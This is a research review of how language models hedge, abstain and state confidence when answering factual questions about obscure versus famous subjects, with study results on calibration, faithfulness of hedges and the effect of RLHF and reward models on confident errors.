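GPT-4 abstained far more often on obscure subjects, but whether it abstained enough depends on how errors are counted. Its wrong answers fell from 23 to 16 per hundred questions asked, while the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 37% to 46%. The second measure is the one that matters to a reader who has an answer from GPT-4. The pattern is the same as with ChatGPT's "certain", though GPT-4's rise is much smaller.

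The averages combine topics with very different results. GPT-4 answered "unsure" to 26% of questions about popular films (the head) and 74% of those about obscure films (the tail). Of the answers it did give about films, 20% were wrong in the head and 57% in the tail. For books, its answers were wrong less often in the tail (42%) than in the head (52%).

Not all models responded to obscurity as GPT-4 did. Fourteen of the 16 abstained more on tail entities than on head entities, but for half of those 14 the difference was less than four percentage points. Vicuna-13B abstained less on tail entities. It is a version of LLaMA-13B with further training to follow instructions, and it abstained on 28.2% of all questions, compared with 1.3% for LLaMA-13B. So the further training made "unsure" answers more common, but didn't concentrate them on the entities where the model's knowledge was weakest.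 Sun and colleagues suspect that differences in this later stage of training also explain why the other models differed so much.

### How much of the doubt comes from the prompt?

How often a model says "unsure" when invited to depends on the exact prompt. When Sun and colleagues replaced the question about China in the prompt with one built from the same template as the question being asked, ChatGPT said "unsure" about 16 percentage points less often. The drop was almost the same for famous and obscure subjects, so the gap between them stayed at about 27 points. This suggests that the difference between the two groups is more reliable than the rate for either group.

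In a separate check on very popular films, GPT-4 answered about 8% more of the questions when told to give its best guess instead of "unsure", and roughly five in eight of the extra answers were right. It had been answering "unsure" to some questions when a hedged answer would have been useful.

Other research has found the same sensitivity outside the topic of rare entities. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested the effect of adding an "Unknown" option to questions. The extra abstentions reached 34.5% on true-or-false questions but at most 7.4% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Without the "Unknown" option, models correctly answered between 52.5% and 83.4% of the affected true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%. The models had therefore abstained on some questions they could answer.

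Asking models to express uncertainty may also have little effect. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. The prompt told them to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. The study counted a fact as unknown to a model if the model answered the matching short question wrong all five times. No model expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of its unknown facts, in either short answers or longer descriptions.

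Yang and colleagues then added ten worked examples of uncertain answers to the prompt. In short answers, Llama-3-8B expressed uncertainty about 86% of the facts outside its knowledge, up from 2%. But the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 89% to 23%, so the examples mostly increased hedging on known and unknown facts alike. The researchers chose subjects of varying frequency, but their main results don't separate famous subjects from obscure ones.

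### What models do unasked

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models hedge more about less popular subjects without being asked to. Its prompts, written in Polish, asked for one sentence on who or what a Polish subject was and did not invite the model to decline. In one test, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused to answer for 24% of well-known athletes, 81% of obscure ones and 64% of invented ones. With 42 names in each group, the difference between obscure and invented athletes could be chance, but the difference between well-known and obscure ones is too large to be.

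A second test covered athletes, writers, musicians and cities across the full range of Wikipedia page views. Gemma refused 44% of the time when asked about real subjects. It refused 52% to 64% of the time for the three groups of people but only 3% for cities, which looks more like general caution about biographies than a response to obscurity. The refusals also did not prevent most errors, as Gemma was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 real subjects it did answer about.

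The other three models in that test never refused, even though one of them, Qwen3-14B, gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real subjects. These questions are hard for a model without much Polish training, and even a "well-known" Polish athlete may be rare in its training text. Brzezinka counted refusals but not hedges, so the results don't show whether any of the wrong answers were qualified with a phrase like "I think".

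Abstention also varies between models that know about the same amount. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave suitable descriptions of the same share of entities, 38.8%, but Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. Three newer models, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, abstained on about half. These figures cover all the entities, so they don't show whether the models abstained more on obscure ones.

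Biographies of little-known people would be a good place to look for unprompted hedges, because long answers have room for them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, had two small models write biographies of 500 people of varying popularity. When not asked to express uncertainty, Llama-3-8B made an average of 20 wrong claims per biography and Mistral-7B made 28. The researchers say such responses typically express no uncertainty. Asking the models to express it reduced the averages to about 15 and 22. The researchers didn't report either result by popularity.

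Answers about obscure people may need more hedges. In the biographies that *SpanUQ* (2026) used for training, measured uncertainty averaged 0.48 for people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 10,000 views a month and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. These scores measure how uncertain the content was, which the wording may not have reflected.

No study turned up that reports how often models hedge without being asked to at different levels of popularity, in short answers or in biographies, though one may exist. The nearest results don't compare famous subjects with obscure ones. *MetaFaith* (2025) notes that PopQA contains many rare entities that are likely to call for expressed uncertainty, but the high decisiveness that Yona and colleagues found on PopQA in 2024 is an average over all its subjects. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues found that five open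 models left three quarters of their wrong answers unhedged, but they compared general questions with specialist ones.

### An experiment to fill the gap

In the missing experiment, researchers would ask the same question, such as "In what city was this person born?", about groups of people who differ in popularity. Using one question avoids the reversal problem in the parent and child sets. The researchers would also have to match the answers across groups, since obscure people may more often come from obscure towns.

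The page-view bands in *SpanUQ* would be a reasonable start, but the band for "fewer than 10,000 views a month" includes both minor actors and people whom hardly anyone has ever looked up. Ten groups of equal size, as Brzezinka used, would show more detail. Page views are also a poor way to rank the rarest entities, so at least one of the models should have public training text in which researchers can count mentions.

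Each model would get the plain question, with no limit on length and no mention of uncertainty. A second run would add a request to hedge, so that spontaneous and requested hedging could be compared on the same subjects. For biographies, the researchers would also need to count the claims in each answer, because a model can react to obscurity by writing less, and a short biography without hedges is less misleading than a long one. Not every model reacts this way. In *Beyond Questions*, Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% of the reference facts at every level of popularity.

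Researchers should replace the names in an answer with placeholders before scoring its decisiveness, as in "I think [person] was born in [city]", so that a language-model judge can't be swayed by knowing whether the statement is true.

The overall hedging rate would be the least informative result because it also depends on accuracy. A model might hedge 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, whoever the subject is. If it gets 90% of questions about famous people right and 20% of questions about obscure people right, it hedges 12% of its answers about the famous and 26% of its answers about the obscure, even though it is equally likely to hedge a wrong answer in both groups. Comparisons should therefore use the hedging rate among wrong answers, the hedging rate among right answers, and the accuracy of unhedged answers, each calculated within one popularity group, with abstentions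 reported separately.

Wrong answers about famous people would be the hardest data to collect. A study needs about 200 wrong answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% hedging rate from a 20% one. A model that is right about famous people 90% of the time would have to answer 2,000 questions about them to produce that many errors.

A rough first estimate would take much less work, because Tao and colleagues have already scored the decisiveness of models' answers to PopQA questions. Sorting those answers by their subjects' page views would show whether decisiveness falls as subjects become more obscure, at least for single-sentence answers.

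## How well do hedges predict errors and reflect the model's own confidence?

Hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, but unless models are asked to hedge, most of their wrong answers contain no hedge. Hedges also reflect the model's own confidence poorly. Models hedge some answers that they would give every time, and don't hedge some that they would change if asked again. Almost all of this evidence is about hedging in general. Some of it comes from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, but none of the studies below compares hedging on obscure and famous subjects.

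### Wrong answers without a hedge

Sadi and colleagues measured hedging that the models were not asked for in five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They pre-registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. One hypothesis was that models still sound sure when they are wrong.

They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing the name or detail the question depended on. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked the answers as right or wrong and sorted them into three levels of certainty. "Hedged" answers contained phrases like "I think" or "might", and "assertive" ones contained boosters like "definitely". All other answers were "qualified", including plain statements and answers with weak hedges such as "likely".

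The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on about a third of the incomplete questions. Without these and a few other abstentions, 1,169 answers remain, of which 44% were wrong. Only 24.7% of the wrong answers were hedged, compared with 11.1% of the right ones. The published percentages give these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64% |
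| Unhedged | 579 | 390 | 40% |

A reader who checked only the hedged answers would have found 128 errors and missed 390. The AUROC was 0.56, close to the 0.57 that Tao and colleagues found for GPT-5-mini on PopQA when they didn't ask it to hedge. Boosters were too rare to help, since only 2.1% of the wrong answers had one.

Questions with a missing name are unusual, so the complete questions are a better guide to ordinary use. The pattern was similar for these questions, with the models hedging 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones. About 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with about 35% of the unhedged ones.

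Removing the name raised the error rate from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only to 27.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. The model mentioned the missing context or said whom or what it assumed the question was about in just 27 of 471 answers. It could also leave its assumption unstated when an obscure person shares a name with a famous one.

The models differed quite a lot in how often they hedged wrong answers. Gemma 4 left 61% of them unhedged and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%. The researchers switched reasoning off in the two Gemma models and ran the other three, which can reason at length before they answer, at the lowest reasoning setting. The results therefore don't show whether longer reasoning would lead to more hedges or better-placed ones.

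The prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have lowered the hedging rate by leading them to drop phrases like "I think". The share of wrong answers with no hedge at all is somewhat below the reported 75.3%, because the "qualified" level includes weak hedges.

The raters also disagreed at first about what counts as a hedge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, scored the answers again and reached 1.0. This shows they ended up applying the same rule, but not that the rule was good. In another part of the scoring, both raters had consistently marked requests for the missing detail as wrong answers, and the researchers later relabelled 247 replies as abstentions.

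The study's "niche" questions cover medicine, law and popular misconceptions rather than rare entities. The models got 57.4% of them wrong, compared with 34.0% of the general questions. A popular misconception is nearly the opposite of an obscure fact, because the wrong answer may be widespread online. The paper doesn't report hedging separately for niche and general questions, so it can't show whether the models hedged more on the harder set.

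### When a trained system chooses the hedge

Hedges predicted errors better in a study where the model didn't choose them on its own. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) examined what models do when facts in the prompt conflict with what they learned in training. They asked 675 questions based on Wikidata, each with four versions of the supporting facts, some of which they had removed or falsified. Each answer had one part reporting the supplied facts and another beginning "As far as I know". The table shows how often the "As far as I know" part was right, grouped by its wording.

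| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Right | Llama-3.1-8B: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy fell in the expected order for both models, but their hedges followed labels assigned by a separate network. Each model first wrote short notes with information about the question. A small network, trained on notes already marked true or false, then estimated the chance that each new note was true, partly from how many of six attempts had produced the same note. This estimate determined whether the note was labelled "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly", and the prompt instructed the model to use matching hedges in its answer. The order in the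 table is therefore mainly evidence that the network worked and that the models could pass on its labels.

Both models made most of their errors without hedging. Two thirds of Qwen's answers contained none of the listed expressions of confidence or doubt, and these flat statements account for 73% of its errors. Only 14% of its errors came with "I believe", "not sure" or a similar hedge. Llama hedged more, and its hedges covered 41% of its errors. If we rank flat statements between "I am confident" and "I believe", the published figures give an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. This is better than the 0.56 in the study by Sadi and colleagues, but still far from reliable.

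A reader who doesn't know the formula behind the labels would probably expect "I am confident" to be right more than 71% or 80% of the time. Pham and Tran designed the network to reward a true and useful note twice as heavily as it penalised a false one, which pushes the wording towards confidence. A useful note needs only a two-in-three chance of being true to be labelled "I am confident", and a one-in-three chance to be labelled "I believe". The accuracies in the table all fall within those limits, so the phrases kept roughly their intended meaning.

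An answer can also warn the reader without a hedge, by saying that two sources conflict. When the supplied facts pointed to a wrong answer, Qwen reported a conflict in 77% of cases, compared with 13% when the facts were right. It gave a wrong final answer with no reported conflict in 11% of the cases with wrong facts, compared with 69% under an ordinary prompt. The 11% and 69% figures aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary prompt asked only for names and so didn't allow a warning. The results also don't apply to closed-book questions, where the model has no second source to compare.

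### Does a phrase keep its meaning?

A hedge would still be useful if it had a stable meaning that readers could learn. If a model's "fairly certain" answers were right 70% of the time on every topic, it wouldn't matter much that another model used the phrase differently. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones. They used seven sets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. The prompt required each answer to include one phrase expressing confidence, so none of the hedges were spontaneous.

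For each phrase, they calculated how often answers containing it were right, and used that rate to predict accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was about 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same dataset and 18 when they came from a different one. Asking the models for a numerical confidence instead gave an error of about 17 points.

The 8-point figure is less impressive than it looks because, within each dataset, answers were about equally accurate whichever phrase the model used. The choice of phrase therefore did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

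Answers with the same phrase were also right more often on easy questions than on hard ones. The accuracy of answers with a given phrase had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset. Liu and colleagues didn't compare famous subjects with obscure ones, but questions about obscure subjects are harder for models, so we would expect the same drop there. In the celebrity test by Ni and colleagues, ChatGPT's "certain" was less reliable for more obscure celebrities.

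Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy varied across datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21 between pairs of datasets. Some of this variation could be noise, since the accuracy of a phrase that appears ten times is uncertain by about 23 percentage points. But the average was still 0.21 among phrases that appeared at least 100 times.

The order can also change within a single topic. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B. Stronger models tended to have smaller errors on a new dataset, at about 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 12 for GPT-4o, compared with 25 for Mistral-7B.

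### Hedges and the model's own confidence

When a model makes an error without hedging, it may give the same wrong answer every time it is asked, showing no sign of doubt, or it may give different answers, in which case repeated sampling would reveal doubt that the wording left out. Sadi and colleagues planned to repeat their questions but didn't, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

In a 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues examined whether models' hedging reflects their uncertainty. They tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on 932 questions each from PopQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. The PopQA questions asked for a work's director, screenwriter, producer or author, or for a person's birthplace or occupation.

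None of the models hedged when given a plain prompt for a one-sentence answer, even though many of their answers were inconsistent. On PopQA, even the most consistent model had an average intrinsic confidence of only about 0.8, meaning that, on average, roughly one in five of its repeated answers contradicted the original.

The table gives their scores for faithfulness (cMFG), on which a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

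| | Gemini Nano | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| PopQA, asked to hedge | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| PopQA, asked to hedge, with examples | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Natural Questions, plain prompt | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Natural Questions, asked to hedge | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
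| Natural Questions, asked to hedge, with examples | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Asking models to hedge helped some of them on PopQA but made little difference on Natural Questions. The best score, Gemini Ultra's 0.70, fell back to 0.53 when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. In two of the best combinations of model, prompt and dataset, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and didn't hedge some that they gave inconsistently.

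Asking for hedges can also change the answer itself. For the question "Who was the screenwriter for The Dress?", the plain prompt produced "Harold Pinter", with no hedge. The prompt that asked for hedges and included examples produced "probably Alex van Warmerdam", who did write the 1996 Dutch film of that name. A comparison of the two prompts may therefore reflect different answers as well as different wording.

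The scores from the hedging prompts also depend on the language model that judged decisiveness. *MetaFaith* tested the 2024 scoring method on 300 PopQA answers with added hedges, and the method's scores correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings of the same phrases. A revised method reached 0.67. The low correlation casts doubt on the exact scores in the rows with hedges, including the 0.70. It hardly affects the result for the plain prompt, because those answers contained no hedges to misjudge.

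*MetaFaith* then used the revised method to audit 16 models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It tested them on ten datasets, including PopQA and SimpleQA, with five prompts that asked for uncertainty in different ways. Much like the 2024 study, it found that the models' wording matched their intrinsic confidence poorly without special instructions, and that a general request to express uncertainty improved the match only slightly. Worked examples helped, but a mismatch remained. A more elaborate prompting method did better, which suggests that some of the mismatch can be corrected.

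The audit also found that leading calibration methods, which try to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, did little for faithfulness and sometimes made it worse. The two goals can conflict, because when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, hedging that answer improves calibration but reduces faithfulness.

Yona and colleagues give two reasons to prefer faithfulness as the goal. First, a model can match its hedges to accuracy only if it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and it is often worst at this where a warning matters most. A model that can't tell them apart has to hedge every answer equally, which they consider useless, but its intrinsic confidence is in principle always available to it. Second, they appeal to honesty. A model trained on conspiracy theories might repeat a falsehood with complete consistency, and "I'm really not sure" would then misrepresent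 its internal state.

Both points are reasonable, but a reader who wants to know where Sokolović was born cares whether the answer is true. Equal hedging is also more useful than they suggest. If a model put "I think" before every answer about an obscure actor and before none about a famous one, readers would know that the answers about obscure actors need checking, though not which of them were wrong.

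### Judging phrases by the model's own standard

These tests may be unfair because they interpret a model's hedges as people would. Liu and Cohan avoided this problem by assigning each phrase a value based on the model's own intrinsic confidence. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets and prompted the models to mark uncertainty.

They then checked how far these values were from the model's intrinsic confidence on new questions. Averaged over the 13 models, the error was about 0.12 on the same dataset and 0.20 on a different one. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but the values for its phrases were also among the closest to one another. Confidence is easy to predict from a phrase when every phrase goes with roughly the same confidence, so a small error doesn't mean the hedges are informative.

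At first sight, the order of the phrases looks much more stable. For most models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the correlation dropped for most models. These are the results for five of them:

| | With "no hedge" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
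| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Much of the stability came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. We can infer something about a model's intrinsic confidence from whether it hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses. Readers therefore have little reason to treat "possibly" as a stronger warning than "I think" in these models' answers, except perhaps in those from Qwen3-1.7B.

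The choice of phrase isn't completely arbitrary, though. On PopQA and other datasets, the values of the phrases formed several clusters, and the clusters were more distinct in larger models. This suggests a larger model may express a few rough levels of confidence, all within a narrow range.

### Why do hedges miss most errors?

Hedged answers are wrong much more often than unhedged ones, yet most errors have no hedge, mainly because hedges are scarce. On the complete questions in the study by Sadi and colleagues, the models gave 698 answers, of which about 273 were wrong and only 96 were hedged. Even if all 96 hedged answers had been wrong, hedges would have covered only 35% of the errors, and the AUROC would have been 0.68. In fact, 61 of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with about 38 expected if the hedges had been placed at random.

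A model can hedge more of its wrong answers by hedging more often, but it usually hedges more of its right answers too. In Pham and Tran's study, Llama hedged 41% of its wrong answers and 22% of its right ones. ChatGPT's labels for the obscure parents were an exception, but the prompt had required it to label every answer.

For rare entities, low accuracy also makes flat statements less reliable, as it did with ChatGPT's "certain". Suppose that a model is right about famous people 90% of the time and about obscure people 20% of the time. Suppose also that it hedges at the rates that Sadi and colleagues found on complete questions, 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones. The chance that an answer is right would then be:

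| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering the wording | 90% | 20% |
| If the answer is unhedged | 91% | 23% |
| If the answer is hedged | 77% | 8% |

In this example, a hedged answer about a famous person is more than three times as likely to be right as a flat statement about an obscure one, so the person's fame is a much better guide to accuracy than the wording. Real models may hedge at different rates for the two groups, as ChatGPT did. But even if the model in this example never hedged a right answer about an obscure person, it would have to hedge nearly 98% of its wrong ones before its flat statements about obscure people were as reliable as those about famous people.

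## Why are wrong answers about obscure subjects stated so firmly?

Models learn from text that seldom hedges, and their later training favours direct answers over cautious ones. Some researchers also think that when a model can't recall a fact, it tends to substitute a better-known name and give it a high probability. There is evidence for each explanation, but it is indirect. The studies below measure probabilities, abstentions or hedging in general, and none of them counts hedges in wrong answers about obscure subjects.

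In a typical example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with just the day and month if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The changing dates suggest that the model had no settled answer. The prompt allowed it to decline, but the required format prevented it from hedging. An explanation therefore has to cover both why a model answers when it doesn't know and why it leaves out "I think" when the format allows it.

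### Copying how people write

A model that learns by predicting human text should hedge about as often as people do in similar text. In their 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The posts are part of the Pile, a large public training dataset. These are the counts per million words:

| | In questions | In answers |
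|---|---|---|
| Boosters such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| Hedges such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

The answers contain about four times as many hedges as boosters, so copying these sites would not teach a model to avoid hedges. But hedges are still rare. At 436 per million words, at most about 4% of hundred-word answers would contain one of the listed phrases. A model that copied this style perfectly would leave most of its answers unhedged, whether they were right or wrong. Some hedges in the posts are only polite, as in "I think this should work for you".

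Posts on Stack Exchange are a poor guide to how people write about obscure actors. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* compared several collections of text and found that the frequency of hedges and boosters depends heavily on the type of text. Reference works usually state a birthplace flatly, because writers who can't find it tend to leave it out rather than say they don't know it. The pattern "[person] was born in [city]" is therefore very common in training text, even though any one obscure person's birthplace rarely appears there.

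Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. They show that a model can produce errors even if its training text contains none, by comparing two tasks: writing true statements, and sorting true statements from false ones. Their result for a model without a prompt is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities would wrongly sort statements drawn from an equal mix of true statements and random errors. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and is small for a model that imitates the text well.

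If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model's probabilities can't separate the right date from the wrong ones, so the misclassification rate is close to one half. There are two valid statements, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. If δ is also small, nearly everything the model writes about such birthdays will be wrong.

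The paper links errors about facts in the training text to how rarely those facts appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect a model trained only on that text to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the formula because its δ would be very large. People write dates far more often than they write that they don't know one. On this account, a model makes firm errors because it is good at imitating writers who mostly knew what they were writing about.

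Imitation explains why "was born in" is the default wording, but not why a model would give a wrong city a high probability or why models hedge differently after further training.

### Substituting a better-known name

*Popular but Wrong*, by Ni and colleagues, examines six models' wrong answers to questions about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named an entity with more Wikipedia sitelinks than the correct one. About 20% to 40% named an entity that appears alongside the question's subject in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer does. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

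The 40% figure is not evidence of a pull towards famous names. If ChatGPT drew its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be better known than the truth. The medians give a clearer picture of ChatGPT's errors:

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitelinks of the correct answer (median) | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Sitelinks of the wrong answer given (median) | 5 | 39 | 186 |
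| Distinct names among the wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |
| Correlation of confidence with co-occurrence | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

When ChatGPT got a film's director wrong, it typically named someone more obscure, but its wrong answers about players' birthplaces were typically better-known cities, and the same few cities kept recurring. The question about Sokolović is most like the birthplace questions. A model with no information about him except that he was Bosnian might guess Sarajevo, the country's best-known city, and in his case that would be correct.

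Ni and colleagues measured confidence, shown in the last row of the table, as the average probability of the answer's tokens. When ChatGPT answered wrongly about films and songs, it was more confident if the name it gave co-occurred more often with the question's subject. This held after they accounted for how well known the two entities were. The correlations for the five open models were also positive but mostly weaker, from 0.18 to 0.27 for films and from 0.14 to 0.46 for songs.

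The link disappeared for birthplaces. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because so few articles mention both a player and a city that the counts hardly vary. The birthplace answers therefore support the explanation for the type of name given, and the film and song answers support it for confidence, but no single dataset supports both.

Across the datasets, the models gave their wrong answers an average probability of 0.765. This figure overstates their confidence because it includes pieces of a name that are easy to predict from the earlier ones, such as "Toro" after "Guillermo del". The same study also sampled several more answers to each question. For the wrong answers, agreement between the samples averaged only 0.32, so the models' intrinsic confidence was much lower than the probabilities suggest. Stating these answers flatly would have hidden much of that uncertainty.

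These results are correlations. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tested the effect of fame more directly, using multiple-choice questions that kept the same correct answer but changed the wrong options. In one version, all three wrong options were better known than the correct answer, and in another they were all less well known. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 58.7% right when the wrong options were better known and 67.3% when they were less well known. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.4% and 64.6%.

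Famous names can lead a strong model to pick a wrong answer. But four smaller open models did about as well or slightly better when the wrong options were famous rather than obscure. The researchers suggest that a famous but irrelevant name can be easier to rule out than a plausible one.

The models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, whether they chose an obscure option or a famous one. Accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones, but much of that drop comes from the test's design, since the famous options were wrong in most versions. The steady confidence suggests that models don't become more cautious when they choose a famous name, but not that fame makes them surer.

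Substitution can help explain which wrong name a model gives and how probable that name is. None of this research measures whether the model would write "He was born in Mostar" or "I think he was born in Mostar".

### Human ratings and reward models

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to be useful in conversation. They usually start by fine-tuning it on example questions and answers. People then compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the developers train a second program, the **reward model**, to predict these choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF). If the people comparing answers dislike hedges, RLHF could teach the model to leave them out.

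In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 and Llama 2 models multiple-choice questions, with prompts that encouraged them to express their certainty. The models used more hedges than boosters before RLHF, but the reverse was true after it.

They also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 question-and-response pairs about capital cities, with responses containing common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The gap between plain statements and boosters was wider than the gap between boosters and hedges, which fits Sadi and colleagues' finding that boosters are rare in models' wrong answers. Plain wording can still mislead, because people in the 2024 study relied on plain statements about as often as on those with boosters.

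The bias was much weaker in the data used to train the reward model. Across four datasets of compared answers, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Boosters were also slightly less common in the preferred texts, at 2.72% versus 2.95%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but do not favor boosters.

Part of this difference could arise because hedged answers are wrong more often, so a rater who rejects one may be objecting to the error rather than the hedge. The test of the reward model avoids this problem by varying the phrase, but it covers only one reward model and one type of question.

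Later research supports the finding for reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to the start of answers. When the correct answer began with one, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Only the hedge was added to the correct answer, so a difference in correctness between hedged and unhedged answers can't explain that drop. All of the reward models also significantly preferred direct but incorrect answers.

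*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models come to prefer harmful answers, offers weak evidence in the other direction. Before any further training, its reward model's preferences between two answers barely correlated (0.07) with the difference in their number of hedges. But the answers in each pair also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a small penalty for hedging.

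Developers sometimes penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write image captions. The caption's length determines how many hedges, such as "possibly" and "might be", the model can use without penalty. Each additional hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, so five cut it by about 39%. The penalty is meant to stop the model from improving its score by hedging everything. This example doesn't involve factual questions, but it shows that rewarding models for avoiding errors can encourage too much hedging, and that correcting for this pushes them toward firmer wording.

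### Does later training make wrong answers more confident?

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of open models with between 7 and 15 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version of it with further training. They asked 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors. The further-trained models made between 560 and 2,061, each 10 to 35 times as many as its base model.

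On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages receive between 10 and 10,000 views a month. This is one of the few results here that bear directly on obscurity. The range leaves out the most famous subjects, but it is very broad.

To see which stage of training was responsible, Huang and colleagues tested four successive versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B from the open Tülu 3 project. The last column is calculated from their figures.

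| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After training on preferences | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After training on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

Confident errors increased almost fourteenfold, but much of the increase came from a general rise in confidence, since confident right answers also became nearly four times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong, which is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe one, roughly tripled.

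Fine-tuning on examples accounts for 25% of the increase in confident errors. Training on preferences then added 46%, and the final stage, which rewards answers that an automatic check marks as correct, added the remaining 29%. Raters' dislike of hedges can explain at most part of the increase, because more than half of it came from stages that don't use preferences.

The preference stage may have this effect even without human raters. In a second series of models, based on Mistral-7B, the preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by AI. Confident errors rose from 13 before the preference stage to 655 after it. The 13 is artificially low because the model then answered in full sentences, and the less predictable wording lowered the average probability. The base model had made 186 confident errors.

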